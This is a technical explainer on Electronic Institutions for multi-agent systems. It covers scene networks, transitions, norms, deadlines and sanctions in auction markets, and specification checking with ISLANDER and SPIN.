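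Sharing one state also means that a scene processes messages one at a time. An auction house selling two lots at once needs two executions of the scene, each with its own state and context. This works well if the two sales are independent, but they may draw on the same money. If Alice has 50 euros of credit, she can bid 40 in both auctions at once. Each bid passes its credit check because neither auction has charged her yet, and if she wins both, she owes 80. D'Inverno and colleagues exclude this kind of problem from their model, which does not cover how to keep agents' recorded attributes, such as credit, correct automatically or how to control agents active in several roles at once.

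## Movement between scenes

The performative structure joins an institution's scenes into a network. It determines where an agent in a given role can go next and when a new execution of a scene can begin. D'Inverno and colleagues liken the passages between scenes to time spent backstage waiting for a cue. Unlike the scenes of a play, however, an institution's scenes can run at the same time.

### Scenes, transitions and arcs

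Arcos and colleagues define a performative structure as a tuple:

`PS = ⟨S, T, s0, sΩ, E, fL, fT, fEO, C, ML, μ⟩`

The right-hand column below fills it in for one corner of the fish market of d'Inverno and colleagues, where a buyer leaves the auction.

| Symbol | Element | For a buyer leaving the auction |
|---|---|---|
| S | Scenes | Dutch Auction, Settlements, Exit and others |
| T | Transitions, which connect scenes | T1 |
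| s0 | Initial scene | the market's entrance |
| sΩ | Final scene | Exit |
| E | Arcs, each between a scene and a transition | out1 from the auction to T1; in1 from T1 to Settlements; in2 from T1 to Exit |
| fL | The label on each arc: which agents may take it, in which roles | (?X, buyer) on out1; (!X, buyer) on in1 and in2 |
| fT | The type of each transition | Or |
| fEO | The type of each arc from a transition to a scene | left open in the example; "one" would do |
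| C | The constraint on each arc | on in2, the buyer has bought nothing |
| ML | The language for writing constraints | comparisons such as !X.purchases == ∅ |
| μ | Whether a scene may have several executions | no, for the Dutch Auction |

The version in Esteva and colleagues lacks C and ML, so an agent's route depends only on its role. With constraints, the route can also depend on what the agent has done. For example, a buyer who has bought fish cannot take the arc to Exit and must go to Settlements, where the accountant is.

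No arc joins two scenes directly, so agents move from a scene to a transition and then to another scene. The label on an arc is a list of alternatives, each naming a group of agents that must travel together. For example, "(?x, buyer) and (?y, seller), or (?z, auctioneer)" would let through a buyer and a seller together, or an auctioneer alone. The question and exclamation marks work as they do in message patterns. On the way into T1, ?X matches whichever buyer arrives, and on the way out !X refers to that same buyer. The role beside the variable may change, so an agent can enter a transition as a trader and leave as a buyer.

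D'Inverno and colleagues add some conditions for a well-formed network. No agent can go back to the initial scene or leave the final scene for another one. A transition can neither lose agents nor introduce new ones, so the same variables must appear on both sides of it. Every scene must lie on some path from the initial scene to the final scene.

### Choosing a route and waiting for others

An Or transition gives agents a choice. At T1, for example, a buyer with no purchases may go to Settlements or straight to Exit.

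It is unclear whether an agent at an Or transition may choose more than one scene. D'Inverno and colleagues first state that the agent selects only one, but later let it ask to join "some target scenes". The first reading is an exclusive or (Xor), and the second is an ordinary or. A buyer at a transition that leads to two kinds of auction could bid in both under the second reading, but would have to pick one under the first. A designer should check which reading the software follows.

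An And transition makes agents wait for one another and then sends them along all its outgoing arcs, so they continue in several scenes in parallel if there is more than one arc. A transition with a single outgoing arc only synchronises the agents. D'Inverno and colleagues use one of these to close the fish market. Once the supervisor has decided to close, the auctioneer, the accountant and the two administrators each leave their scene for the And transition. When the last of the four arrives, they all leave for Exit together, and the institution records the market as closed.

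Inside a transition, the formal model works as follows:

1. An arriving agent gives up its role, becomes a guest again and joins a queue. There is one queue for each variable on the incoming arcs.
2. The agent states which scene executions it wants to join and in which roles. It can change these targets while it waits.
3. The institution looks at the agents at the front of the queues. When they make up a group that an outgoing label allows, it moves them to a list of agents ready to leave.
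4. Each agent on that list waits until its target execution reaches a state in which its new role may enter and has room for it.

Even an agent at an Or transition may have to wait, because its chosen scene may be at a point where agents cannot enter. The institution considers only the front of each queue, so an agent that lacks permission for its next role can delay all the agents behind it.

Agents that leave an And transition together may arrive at different times. In the software of Esteva and colleagues, each agent enters each of its target scenes independently once the transition has released it. A designer who needs everyone present before the conversation starts has to set minimum numbers of agents in the scene itself.

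### Joining one, some, all or a new execution

The type of a transition determines which scenes an agent goes to. Any of those scenes may have several executions running, and the type of the arc determines which executions the agent joins. The examples below use an imaginary market with several auction rooms.

| Arc type | What the agent joins | Example |
|---|---|---|
| one | a single current execution | a buyer goes to the room selling squid |
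| some | a subset of the current executions | a buyer follows three rooms out of ten |
| all | every current execution | an inspector watches every sale |
| new | an execution created for the occasion | an auctioneer opens another room |

An arc of type "all" covers only the executions running at the time, so the inspector would need another way into executions that start later. Only a "new" arc starts an execution instead of joining one, so D'Inverno and colleagues require that any role on such an arc can enter the target scene in its initial state. If the label on a "new" arc names a group, the whole group shares the new execution. A designer could use this to give each pair of negotiators a separate execution.

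### A double-auction market

Esteva and colleagues illustrate this with a double auction, in which buyers and sellers both name prices and a manager then matches them. The institution has four scenes. Agents enter through the root scene and leave through the output scene. In the meetingRoom, traders tell a trade manager which commodities they want to buy or sell. When enough of them are interested in the same commodity, the manager opens a tradeRoom for it. Only one meetingRoom runs, but any number of tradeRooms can run at once. Traders become buyers or sellers when they enter a tradeRoom.

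Arcos, Esteva and colleagues specify the roles and the tradeRoom scene in *An Integrated Development Environment for Electronic Institutions*. The trader role includes the buyer and seller roles, so a trader needs no further permission to take on either. The manager's role is internal, and no agent can be both manager and trader. Bidding in the tradeRoom starts in state w0. The first offer moves the scene to w1, where further offers may follow until a timeout of 5,000, presumably milliseconds. The scene then moves to w3, where the manager works out the contracts, and to the final state, w2, when the contracts are announced. Buyers and sellers can enter in w0 or w1 and leave in w0 or w2. The manager can enter only in w0 and leave only in w2.

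In the run that Esteva and colleagues monitored, a trade manager, two buyers and two sellers took part in a tradeRoom numbered 34. The manager's name, tradeMgr, and one buyer's name, BIGWire, come from that run. The other three names, the commodity, the arc types and the order of moves are invented here to show how the network could operate.

Suppose tradeMgr leaves the meetingRoom through an And transition with a "new" arc to the tradeRoom and a "one" arc back to the meetingRoom. The traders leave through an Or transition with a "one" arc to the tradeRoom. BIGWire and Alice want to buy copper wire, and Carla and Dan want to sell it.

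| Move | In the meetingRoom | In a tradeRoom | In root or output |
|---|---|---|---|
| All five enter the institution | nobody | none open | root: all five |
| They go to the meetingRoom | tradeMgr; BIGWire, Alice, Carla and Dan as traders | none open | nobody |
| tradeMgr opens a trade in copper wire | tradeMgr; the four traders | 34: tradeMgr | nobody |
| BIGWire and Carla join it | tradeMgr; Alice and Dan as traders | 34: tradeMgr; BIGWire as buyer; Carla as seller | nobody |
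| Alice and Dan join it | tradeMgr | 34: tradeMgr; BIGWire and Alice as buyers; Carla and Dan as sellers | nobody |
| The trade ends and everyone leaves the room | tradeMgr | 34 has closed | output: all five |
| The traders leave the institution | tradeMgr | none open | output: tradeMgr |
| tradeMgr opens a room for newcomers | tradeMgr | 50: tradeMgr | output: tradeMgr |

The monitored run reached a similar point, with meetingRoom still active, room 34 finished, and a manager waiting alone in room 50 for buyers and sellers. In the table, tradeMgr stays in output after the first trade because an agent cannot leave the institution while it is taking part in any scene or transition.

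Whether the traders can enter the tradeRoom depends on its timeout. The scene has no minimum number of buyers or sellers, so it can start as soon as the manager is there. If the traders take longer than the timeout to arrive and nobody makes an offer, the room moves to w3, where nobody can enter. Dan would then be waiting at the transition for a room he can never enter, although he could choose another target.

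Requiring at least one buyer and one seller would prevent the scene from starting without them. But the manager can leave only in w2, so if no traders came, it would be stuck in the room. One remedy is to let the manager leave in w0 too.

### One agent in several scenes at once

After the third move in the table, tradeMgr is in two scenes. D'Inverno and colleagues represent this by treating an agent as a set of "agent processes", one for each scene or transition it is taking part in. Each process has one role and belongs to one execution. An agent can therefore be a buyer in one scene and a seller in another, unless a rule makes the two roles incompatible.

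The agent's own reasoning connects the processes, and the institution does not regulate it. If BIGWire sees copper sell cheaply in one room, it may lower its offer in the next, and the institution needs no rule for this. But the institution must keep its own records consistent across scenes, or a buyer could spend the same credit in two auctions.

Parallel participation can also conflict with the minimum number of agents a scene requires in each role. On the route described above, tradeMgr leaves the meetingRoom for a moment before returning to it. Esteva and colleagues specify that an agent cannot leave a scene if its role would then fall below the minimum. If the meetingRoom requires one manager at all times, tradeMgr cannot leave to open a tradeRoom. The designer has to add a second manager or set the minimum to zero.

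The feature is hard to reproduce elsewhere. Joseph and colleagues translate scenes into a coordination language, but they found no way to express the feature in it.

### What a network adds to a single protocol

In a network, the same seven-state scene serves for every auction with rising prices, and a "new" arc opens another auction when somebody wants one. A designer who wrote the whole market as one protocol would have to set a maximum number of auctions in advance, and the graph would grow even faster than the one for confirmations that may come in any order. Two of these auctions running side by side would need 49 states, and ten would need more than 282 million.

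Arcos and colleagues describe nine scenes in MASFIT, a system for remote bidding at several fish markets. Four belong to the federation of markets as a whole and have one execution each: the entrance, the exit, the admission of buyers, and an information desk with historical data. Another four have one execution per auction house: admission to that house, the registration of lots, the auction, and the results. In the ninth scene, a buyer agent instructs the simple program that bids for it. This scene has one execution per buyer agent at each house that admits it. With three houses and ten buyer agents admitted to all of them, the nine scenes would have 4 + 12 + 30 = 46 executions.

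Admission has two stages because each auction house wants to decide for itself who may bid there, so a buyer agent may have access to some houses and not others. In the network, an agent first goes through admission to the federation, then moves to the information desk, and from there to the admission scene of each house it wants to enter. Only agents admitted to a house receive news of its lots. Agents that have not been admitted have no route to the auction scene, so that scene needs no rule to exclude them.

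D'Inverno and colleagues call the movement of participants between scenes role flow, as opposed to information flow, and argue that languages for describing business processes, such as BPMN and BPEL, don't provide it. Those languages define the messages that connect processes, whereas a performative structure defines where a participant can go and in what role. A performative structure also makes scenes easier to replace. A market could switch from falling to rising prices by replacing one scene, without changing registration or payment, as long as the new scene has the same roles and suitable entry and exit states.

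### Stranded agents

The network also creates a fault that a single scene cannot have, in which an agent leaves one scene and never reaches another. This is most likely to happen at a transition. Suppose the buyer-administrator's program crashes just before the fish market closes. The other three members of staff have already left their scenes and are waiting for it at the transition. A scene could recover through a timeout, but the definition of a transition contains only a name and a type, so nothing ends the wait. Choosing new targets does not help either, because an And transition requires agents to take every outgoing arc, and this one has a single arc to Exit.

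If an And transition pairs each buyer with a seller, and three buyers and two sellers arrive, one buyer will be left over even if no program fails.

The rule that every scene must lie on a path from entrance to exit does not catch such cases, because it only requires that arcs connect the scenes, regardless of who may take them or who must wait. A network could satisfy the rule and still send buyers round in a circle if only sellers can use the path to the exit. Before the institution opens, the framework's graphical editor checks for places where agents would be blocked, but checking the specification cannot establish that a particular agent will turn up.

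And transitions are therefore safer for staff, whom the operator can replace, than for outsiders. In the double-auction market, traders wait in the meetingRoom, which is a scene, so the designer can provide timeouts and exits there. A trader whose commodity attracts no interest can register another or leave the market.

The rules for closing the fish market have a less obvious fault, because they set conditions only for the staff. Once the supervisor decides to close, the accountant can leave Settlements while a buyer who has just won a box is still on the way there. The buyer cannot go to Exit because it has made a purchase. Rules within Settlements might keep the accountant there, but the example does not specify that scene. A constraint on the accountant's arc could require every purchase to be settled first, but then one buyer who refused to pay could stop the staff from closing the market,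 since the network has no way to force payment.

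## Norms: obligations that carry from one scene to another

Norms are rules that turn messages in one scene into obligations in another. Without them, a specification does not connect winning a box of fish with paying for it. The auction of a box ends when the auctioneer declares it sold. The settlement scene specifies how a buyer pays, but not who owes what. The performative structure can keep a buyer with purchases from reaching the exit, but it does not record the debt.

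A designer could add payment to the auction graph, so that the scene moved to the next box only after the winner had paid. The other buyers would then have to wait for each winner to pay, and nobody could pay for several purchases at once.

### The rule form of 2004

In their 2004 paper on AMELI, the software that runs Electronic Institutions, Esteva and colleagues give norms this form:

`done(s1, γ1) ∧ … ∧ done(sm, γm) ∧ e1 ∧ … ∧ ek ∧ ¬done(sm+1, γm+1) ∧ … ∧ ¬done(sm+n, γm+n) → obl1 ∧ … ∧ oblp`

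Each s is a scene and each γ an illocution scheme, so done(s, γ) is true once an agent has sent a message matching γ in scene s. The symbol ∧ means "and", ¬ means "not", and each e is a condition on the values in the messages. The obligations on the right hold while agents have sent the first group of messages, the conditions are true, and nobody has yet sent the second group. Each obligation consists of an agent, a message and the scene in which the agent must send it.

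The negation is "defeasible", which means that the software infers that the buyer owes the money while there is no payment message, and withdraws that conclusion when one arrives.

In the earlier auction with rising prices, Bob the auctioneer sold box 17 to Dan for 11 euros. A payment norm for that market could look like this:

| Part of the norm | Content |
|---|---|
| Message sent | in the auction: inform(?x: auctioneer, all: buyer, sold(?good, ?price, ?y)) |
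| Condition | ?price > 0 |
| Message not yet sent | in settlement: inform(!y: buyer, ?z: accountant, pay(!good, !price)) |
| Obligation | !y must send that payment message in settlement |

The variables keep their values throughout the norm, so the price that Dan has to pay is the one that Bob announced.

### From a sale to a debt and its discharge

AMELI splits each norm into two rules. When the first group of messages has arrived and the conditions hold, the activation rule adds the obligations to the list that the agent's governor keeps and creates a fulfilment rule with the recorded values filled in. When the second group of messages has arrived, the fulfilment rule removes the obligations, and the software then deletes that rule.

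When Bob announces that box 17 is sold to Dan for 11 euros, the activation rule records the box, the price and the buyer. It adds the debt to Dan's list and creates a fulfilment rule that only Dan's message pay(box17, 11) satisfies. Suppose Dan then wins box 18 for 9 euros, and the settlement scene lets him name any amount when he pays.

| Event | Dan's pending debts | Payments the fulfilment rules await |
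|---|---|---|
| Bob declares box 17 sold to Dan at 11 | 11 for box 17 | pay(box17, 11) |
| Bob declares box 18 sold to Dan at 9 | 11 for box 17; 9 for box 18 | pay(box17, 11); pay(box18, 9) |
| Dan sends pay(box17, 10) | unchanged | unchanged |
| Dan sends pay(box17, 11) | 9 for box 18 | pay(box18, 9) |
| Dan sends pay(box18, 9) | none | none |

The recorded values keep the two debts separate. If the fulfilment rule still had open variables, any payment would satisfy it, and Dan could clear the debt of 11 euros by paying 9 for the other box. The rule matches whole messages and does no arithmetic, so the payment of 10 euros in the third row doesn't reduce the debt to 1 euro. A designer who wants to allow instalments has to record each buyer's balance as an attribute.

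Old messages can also cancel new obligations, because the rules apply to everything the agent has sent and received. Suppose box numbers restart every morning and Dan buys box 17 for 11 euros two days in a row. Unless the software discards old messages, the first payment satisfies the fulfilment rule for the second purchase, and the new debt disappears at once. Giving each sale a unique number would prevent this.

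Splitting the norm can change its meaning. Suppose a norm obliges Dan both to pay for a box and to collect it. Under the formula, the obligations hold only while he has sent neither message, so paying would also end his duty to collect. The two rules keep both obligations in force until he has sent both messages, so he would still be obliged to pay after he had paid. Designers can avoid the discrepancy by writing a separate norm for each obligation.

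### The form built on "uttered"

Arcos and colleagues, whose article appeared in a journal in 2005, write norms with a single predicate:

`uttered(s1, [w1], i1) ∧ … ∧ e1 ∧ … → uttered(s′1, [w′1], i′1) ∧ … ∧ e′1 ∧ …`

Here uttered(s, w, i) means that an agent has sent a message matching the scheme i while scene s was in state w. The square brackets mark the state as optional for the designer. If agents have sent the messages on the left and the conditions there hold, agents must send the messages on the right.

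The later form moves the discharging message from the left of the arrow to the right and drops the separate term for the obligation. In the 2004 form, the message an agent is obliged to send can differ from the message that discharges the obligation. A designer could oblige Dan to pay but keep the obligation pending until the accountant confirms receipt. In the later form, the two messages are always the same, but the designer can set conditions on that message. For example, requiring ?paid ≥ !price would let Dan pay 12 euros for a box that cost 11.

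The 2004 form determines what Dan owes at any moment, while the later form is a condition on the whole record. Right after a sale, the record does not yet satisfy that condition. To use the later form, the software still needs a procedure that turns the formula into a list of debts.

The later form, as Arcos and colleagues state it, also does not require the payment to come after the sale. *Verifying Norm Consistency in Electronic Institutions*, a 2004 paper by Esteva, Rodríguez-Aguilar and colleagues, includes that requirement in the same formula. The first message on the right must have a later time stamp than the last message on the left.

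### Integrity norms and norm consistency

*Verifying Norm Consistency* calls such a formula an obligation and distinguishes it from an integrity norm, which defines a combination of messages that must not occur. An integrity norm has the same left-hand side, but on the right it has only ⊥, the logical symbol for a contradiction, which here stands for a violation. For example, a market could use this norm to stop sellers from bidding for their own fish:

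`uttered(registration, inform(?x: seller, ?z: seller-administrator, register(?good))) ∧ uttered(auction, commit(!x: buyer, ?w: auctioneer, bid(!good, ?price))) → ⊥`

Neither scene's graph could express this, because each covers only the messages in its own scene. Making the seller and buyer roles incompatible would prevent the abuse but would also stop fishermen from buying each other's fish.

The paper then defines an institution as norm-consistent if its scenes, and the connections between them, allow at least one complete dialogue that violates no integrity norm and leaves no obligation pending.

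A small invented market fails this test. It has two scenes, settlement and then the auction, and each runs once. In the auction's only path, the auctioneer offers a box, a buyer bids, and the auctioneer declares the box sold. The market's single norm obliges the winner to pay in the settlement scene after the sale. Every complete dialogue contains a sale with no settlement after it, and so ends with an unpaid debt. Putting settlement after the auction makes the market consistent.

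A much worse repair also passes the consistency check. Suppose the designer leaves the scenes in the wrong order but adds an edge that lets the auctioneer withdraw a box nobody wants. A dialogue without a sale creates no debt, so it complies with the norm, and the market counts as consistent. Yet a buyer who wins a box still has no way to pay for it. One compliant dialogue is therefore weak evidence that the norms are workable. A designer would want to know that an agent can meet an obligation from every point where it might acquire one.

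Esteva and colleagues propose testing for consistency by trying out values for the variables in search of a compliant dialogue. If all the sets of values are finite, the search always ends, though its running time grows exponentially in the worst case. The same method could extract the part of an institution where a given norm never binds anyone, so that agents could avoid paths that lead to obligations. For the payment norm, that would be the part of the market where nobody buys anything.

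### When the buyer never pays

Neither basic form can express a deadline or a penalty. An obligation in the 2004 form specifies an agent, a message and a scene, but no time. If Dan doesn't pay, the software cannot distinguish him from a buyer who is about to pay, so his debt stays on the list as long as the institution runs and never becomes a violation.

The form built on "uttered" can express a deadline indirectly, because messages carry time stamps and conditions can compare them. If t is the time of the sale in seconds and t′ the time of the payment, the condition t′ ≤ t + 900 gives Dan fifteen minutes. But the condition only limits which payments count. Nothing happens when the fifteen minutes end, because only messages can satisfy the formula. If Dan pays a minute late, neither that payment nor any later one will match, so he can never clear the debt.

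Dan may also be able to leave without paying, because AMELI does not check an agent's obligations when it asks to exit. A constraint on the buyer's route can keep Dan's program inside the institution until he has paid, but he can still switch the program off.

Aldewereld and colleagues discuss a buyer who wins an item and then disconnects, by accident or on purpose. The institution can easily detect the missing payment, but it has trouble punishing an agent that has left. They suggest that the institution take a deposit from every agent on entry, return it when the agent leaves if there have been no violations, and otherwise use it to pay for the item. This replaces a norm that is hard to enforce with two that are easier to enforce.

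A deposit covers a buyer's debts only up to its own amount. If buyers deposit 50 euros, the market can recover the 20 that Dan owes for his two boxes, but a buyer who wins fish worth 80 and disappears leaves the market 30 short. To avoid that loss, the market would have to reject any bid that takes a buyer's debts above the deposit.

### Sanctions the violator performs, and sanctions others may apply

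In *Specifying and Enforcing Norms in Artificial Institutions* (AAMAS 2008), Fornara and Colombetti criticised several proposals for not examining closely enough why an agent ought to comply with norms and what happens if it does not. One was the work on ISLANDER, the graphical editor for Electronic Institutions. They wrote that the sanctions in its norm language were "defined but not discussed in detail". The two basic forms contain no sanctions, so the criticism is too mild for them.

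In one model, a norm specifies a debtor, a creditor, an event that activates it, an action and a time interval for the action. It also specifies active sanctions, which the violator must carry out, such as paying a fine, and passive sanctions, which other agents are authorised to impose on the violator, such as lowering its reputation.

Under such a norm, Dan might have fifteen minutes to pay his 11 euros. If he misses the deadline, his commitment changes from "pending" to "violated". He could then have a day to pay the 11 euros plus a 2-euro fine, and paying would change the commitment to "extinguished". If he misses that deadline too, it becomes "irrecoverable". Meanwhile, the accountant would be authorised to bar him from further auctions.

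The accountant is authorised to bar Dan but not obliged to, so it might spare a regular customer. If the designer wants punishment to be certain, a second norm must oblige the accountant to act. But the accountant could violate that norm too, so the designer would need a third. Fornara and Colombetti let the designer decide where to stop. To guarantee a punishment, the designer can assign it to the interaction system itself, which can only follow its specification.

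### Norm languages with deadlines and penalties

In *Implementing Norms in Electronic Institutions*, García-Camino, Noriega and Rodríguez-Aguilar (2005) considered AMELI robust but its norms too restrictive and not expressive enough. They proposed a language with three kinds of norm (OBLIGED, PERMITTED and FORBIDDEN), each of which can apply before, after or between given times or messages. A separate SANCTION clause changes an agent's attributes when the agent violates a norm, and can also reward an agent that complies.

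In one of their examples, a store manager has to deliver an item within 15 days of payment. The software enforces the norm as follows:

1. When the buyer pays, a rule records the obligation, calculates the deadline and prepares a second rule.
2. When the 15 days are over, the software activates the second rule, which checks whether the delivery message has arrived and records a violation if it has not.
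3. A third rule responds to the violation by taking 100 off the violator's credit.

The second step supplies what the basic forms lack, since the passage of time can now set off a rule without any message.

But the printed code contains mistakes. The store manager is obliged to deliver, but the second rule checks for a delivery message from the payee, so it records a violation against the payee even when the store manager has delivered on time. In another example, delivery has to take place between 3 and 15 days after the sale, but the rule for day 15 records a violation without checking for a delivery. Both mistakes are easy to correct, but if they were left in, the system would punish agents that had done nothing wrong.

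A year later, *Norm-Oriented Programming of Electronic Institutions* (García-Camino, Rodríguez-Aguilar and colleagues, 2006) proposed a "machine language" for norms, a lower-level language into which designers could translate other languages. The software keeps a set of facts about the institution, including every agent's current permissions, prohibitions and obligations. Each rule adds or removes facts when its conditions hold.

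The language lets a designer choose, rule by rule, between preventing an action and punishing it. The paper applies both methods to buyers in a falling-price auction who bid more than they have. Suppose Alice has 8 euros of credit and the price of a box is 10 euros. The preventive rule prohibits her from bidding. Under the punitive rule she may bid, but if she wins, she loses a tenth of the price, leaving her with 7 euros. The auctioneer then has to offer the box again at 12 euros.

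The preventive rule is too broad as printed, because it prohibits Alice from bidding for that box at any price, even though she could afford it once the price dropped by two euros. The designer would need another rule to lift the prohibition when the price has fallen far enough.

Aldewereld and colleagues have staff agents called enforcers punish violations. Their approach reuses the formula for integrity norms, but to detect violations that have already happened. A second set of rules determines what the enforcers must do about each violation. In their example, an agent that smokes in a scene loses 50 credits.

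To detect broken obligations, they translate each one into such a formula. "Dan must pay if he wins" becomes "if Dan has won and has not paid, there is a violation". Without a deadline, this puts Dan in violation as soon as Bob declares the sale, before Dan can reach the settlement scene, whereas the basic 2004 form never detects a violation. Their version with a deadline also detects a violation too early, because it checks whether Dan has paid before the deadline but not whether the deadline has passed. The software would have to delay the check until then, as the 2005 language does.

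### Norms for agents in several scenes

In AMELI, the rules for an agent's norms can use only the messages the agent sent or received. This is enough for the payment norm, because Bob announces the sale to all buyers. But suppose a carrier tells the accountant that the last van leaves at noon, and this should oblige Dan to collect his fish by then. The message never reaches Dan's governor, so the norm cannot take effect there.

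Criado, Argente and colleagues, in *Norm enforceability in Electronic Institutions*, raise the same objection to Moses, another toolkit that checks each agent's messages at a local interface. They say the problem is addressed in a 2007 paper by Gaertner, Garcia-Camino and colleagues, *Distributed norm management in regulated multiagent systems*. Its model, the Normative Structure, is designed for agents that take part in several related activities. What an agent says in one activity can create obligations, permissions and prohibitions that spread to others. A separate, distributed level of the software tracks these norms.

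A single central register of norms would be simpler, but Vasconcelos, García-Camino and colleagues warn in *Distributed norm management for multi-agent systems* that it would be a bottleneck and a single point of failure. In a busy market, every message in every auction would have to pass through the register, and if it crashed, no scene would have working norms.

### Rules that an agent cannot break

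Researchers disagree about whether an agent that cannot break a rule is following a norm. In *Regulating Virtual Interactions*, Noriega describes Electronic Institutions as deontic theories, sets of statements about what is obligatory, permitted and forbidden. Compliance is still strict, because the governor leaves an agent no way to break a convention. On this view, a rule is a norm because of its content, however the software enforces it. Noriega considers this strictness suitable for electronic commerce, where the parties want to know their risks in advance. It suits hospitals less well, because physicians must handle cases that no protocol covers.

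Aldewereld and colleagues take the opposite view because they want to protect the agents' autonomy. Criado and colleagues add that no institution can control everything its agents do, and that an agent may break a rule to help the organisation work better.

The critics have a good logical argument. Deontic logic, the logic of obligation and permission, is useful because what ought to happen can differ from what does happen. If the software makes every violation impossible, that difference disappears, and "Alice ought not to bid after the timeout" adds nothing to "Alice cannot bid after the timeout". Participants in the market also cannot learn from forced compliance which buyers are reliable. The 2006 language partly addresses this second problem by recording the messages agents attempt separately from those the institution accepts, so an attempt can count against an agent even when the software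 blocks it.

However, the premise of the dispute is only half true of Electronic Institutions. Governors can block messages but cannot compel agents to send them, so agents cannot break the scene graphs but can break the payment obligation, which the framework calls a norm. Dan can break it by doing nothing. Noriega's description is therefore too strong for obligations of this kind, as is the statement by Criado and colleagues that governors prevent agents from violating their commitments. The basic forms have a different flaw, which is that the software never detects Dan's violation.

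Agents can break some norms no matter how an institution enforces them, because these norms concern what agents do outside it. Criado and colleagues describe such a case in mWater, an electronic market for the right to use water in Spain. A national norm requires the parties to register every transfer of a right within 15 days of signing, but a local norm leaves it to them to start the registration. If they never do, the seller still counts as the owner and can keep acting as one. The institution cannot observe this violation until it leads to a conflict. The designers therefore added a grievance procedure, which any participant can start if they suspect that others have broken a norm, but if nobody complains, the transfer stays unregistered and the parties go unpunished.

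## Checking a specification before agents enter

Some faults in a specification stop a market even when its agents behave well. For example, the auctioneer may have no way to declare a sale, or a buyer may owe a payment in a scene it cannot reach. Designers can use the institute's suite of tools to look for such faults before the institution opens. They write the specification in ISLANDER, a graphical editor that also checks its structure. They can then run the institution with trial agents in the SIMDEI simulator. A third tool, aBUILDER, generates part of those agents' code.

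### Drawing and typing the rules

In ISLANDER, the designer draws the relationships between roles, the graph of each scene, and the network that connects the scenes. The designer enters everything else as text. Arcos and colleagues give the example of a message scheme, which is entered in separate fields for the particle, sender, receiver, content and time. When a field refers to something already in the specification, the designer usually picks it from a menu. This prevents slips such as writing "bidder" in a market whose role is called "buyer".

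Sierra and colleagues divide the work into eight steps: roles, a list of scenes, the network, the graph of each scene, the vocabulary, the information the institution has to keep, the norms, and a final check against the designer's goals. In practice, the designer returns to earlier steps while working on later ones. When the team drew the routes into the booking scene of their travel institution, they found that hotels and airlines would do the same job there, so they added a role, Booking Provider, that both could take.

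ISLANDER exports the finished specification as XML, a structured text format that other programs can read. AMELI, the software that runs institutions, loads the exported file, so the operator can change a rule without reprogramming the platform.

### Four static checks

The designer can run ISLANDER's checks at any time. The tool lists the errors, and clicking on one opens the element that caused it. The table summarizes the four checks that Arcos and colleagues describe and gives an invented example of a specification that would fail each one.

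| Check | What ISLANDER inspects | Faulty specification | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrity | Every element that the specification refers to exists | The designer deletes the Settlements scene but keeps a norm that mentions it | The norm refers to a missing scene |
| Liveness | The network never blocks agents; every role can reach its scenes; agents can get from every scene to the final one | Settlements has a buyer and an accountant, but the arcs into it carry only buyers | The accountant cannot reach its own scene |
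| Protocol correctness | The initial state leads to every other state; every state leads to a final one; the labels fit the scene's dialogical framework | The rising-price auction lacks the messages "sold" and "withdrawn" | Once the bidding times out, the scene can never end |
| Correctness of norms | Norms are well formed, and agents can reach the scenes where they must fulfil them | Only sellers and the accountant may enter Settlements, but a norm obliges buyers to pay there | Buyers cannot reach the scene where they must pay |

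A misspelt label would also fail the protocol check. In the double auction that Arcos and colleagues specify, the message types are inform, failure and request, but in their printed list of messages the manager announces the contracts with "inforn".

These checks examine only references and paths, so a specification can pass them and still be wrong. If the designer picks "seller" from a menu instead of "buyer" for the payment norm, the norm still refers to a role that exists. The rising-price auction stops if the auctioneer's program crashes after a bid, even though its graph has a path from that state to the end. A constraint can also make a path in the graph unusable, as in the fish auction whose auctioneer cannot declare a sale above the reserve price.

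The check on norms is harder to judge, because Arcos and colleagues do not specify where the path to the payment scene must start. In the earlier example of a market where settlement comes before the auction, buyers can reach settlement from the entrance, but not after they have won something. ISLANDER would detect this problem only if it searched from the scene where the debt arises. That search would be stricter than the test for norm consistency, which needs only one compliant dialogue.

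### Model checking with MABLE and SPIN

A model checker is a program that searches all the states a finite system can reach to determine whether a stated property holds. Given enough time and memory, the search always ends with a yes or a no, but the number of states can quickly become too large for the computer to handle.

In *Model Checking Agent Dialogues*, Walton recommends model checking for agent protocols because messages from several agents can interleave in more ways than even an experienced designer can foresee. Model checking also lets designers test properties they choose, whereas ISLANDER's checks are fixed.

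In 2002, Huget, Esteva and colleagues, in *Model Checking Electronic Institutions*, connected ISLANDER to SPIN, a widely used model checker. The link was MABLE, which Wooldridge, Huget and colleagues (2006), in *Model Checking for Multiagent Systems*, describe as a C-like programming language whose agents also have beliefs, desires and intentions. The procedure works as follows:

1. A prototype tool called trans reads the text of an ISLANDER scene and extracts its graph.
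2. It writes a MABLE program in which a single agent moves from state to state. Where the graph branches, the agent may take any branch.
3. It adds a claim for each state.
4. The MABLE compiler translates the program and the claims into SPIN's input languages, and SPIN tests the claims.
5. The tool reads SPIN's output and reports any problems to the ISLANDER editor.

The claims concern whether the scene can end properly, and each asserts the opposite of what the designer wants. With the variable names shortened, the claim for state W1 is:

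`[]((state == W1) -> []!(exit))`

The symbol [] means "always" and ! means "not", so the claim is that once the scene has been in W1, it never ends properly. The designer hopes that SPIN will refute this by finding a run that passes through W1 and ends properly. If SPIN refutes the matching claim for every state, the scene can end properly from any of them.

Huget and colleagues give two examples. The first is the scene that admits buyers to the fish market:

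| State | What has happened | What can happen next |
|---|---|---|
| W0 | nothing | a buyer asks for admission, giving a login and password (to W1) |
| W1 | a buyer has asked | the admitter accepts (to W2) or refuses (to W3) |
| W2 | the admitter has accepted | another request (to W1), or the admitter closes (to W4) |
| W3 | the admitter has refused | another request (to W1), or the admitter closes (to W4) |
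| W4 | the scene has ended | nothing |

Every state leads to W4, so SPIN should refute all five claims. This shows that the scene can end, but not that it will. Huget and colleagues suggest also checking that whenever the scene is in W2, it eventually reaches W4. The graph does not guarantee this, because the scene can alternate between W1 and W2 forever if requests keep coming and the admitter keeps accepting them. ISLANDER's own check would not reveal the problem, since a path to W4 exists.

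The second example is a scene for shutting down. An agent called the terminator announces that the application is closing. Three members of staff (the accountant, the agora-keeper and cerberus) acknowledge this in any order, and the terminator then declares the application closed. The graph needs eight states and twelve edges to allow the three acknowledgements in any order, plus one state and one edge at each end. Here too, the final state can be reached from every other state.

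As printed, however, this scene has two faults that the claims about ending do not reveal. The terminator makes its announcement in W0, but the other agents can enter only afterwards, in W1, so none of them is there to receive it. The scene also sets no minimum number of agents for the three staff roles, so it can start without an accountant. The third acknowledgement then never comes, and the other staff cannot leave without it.

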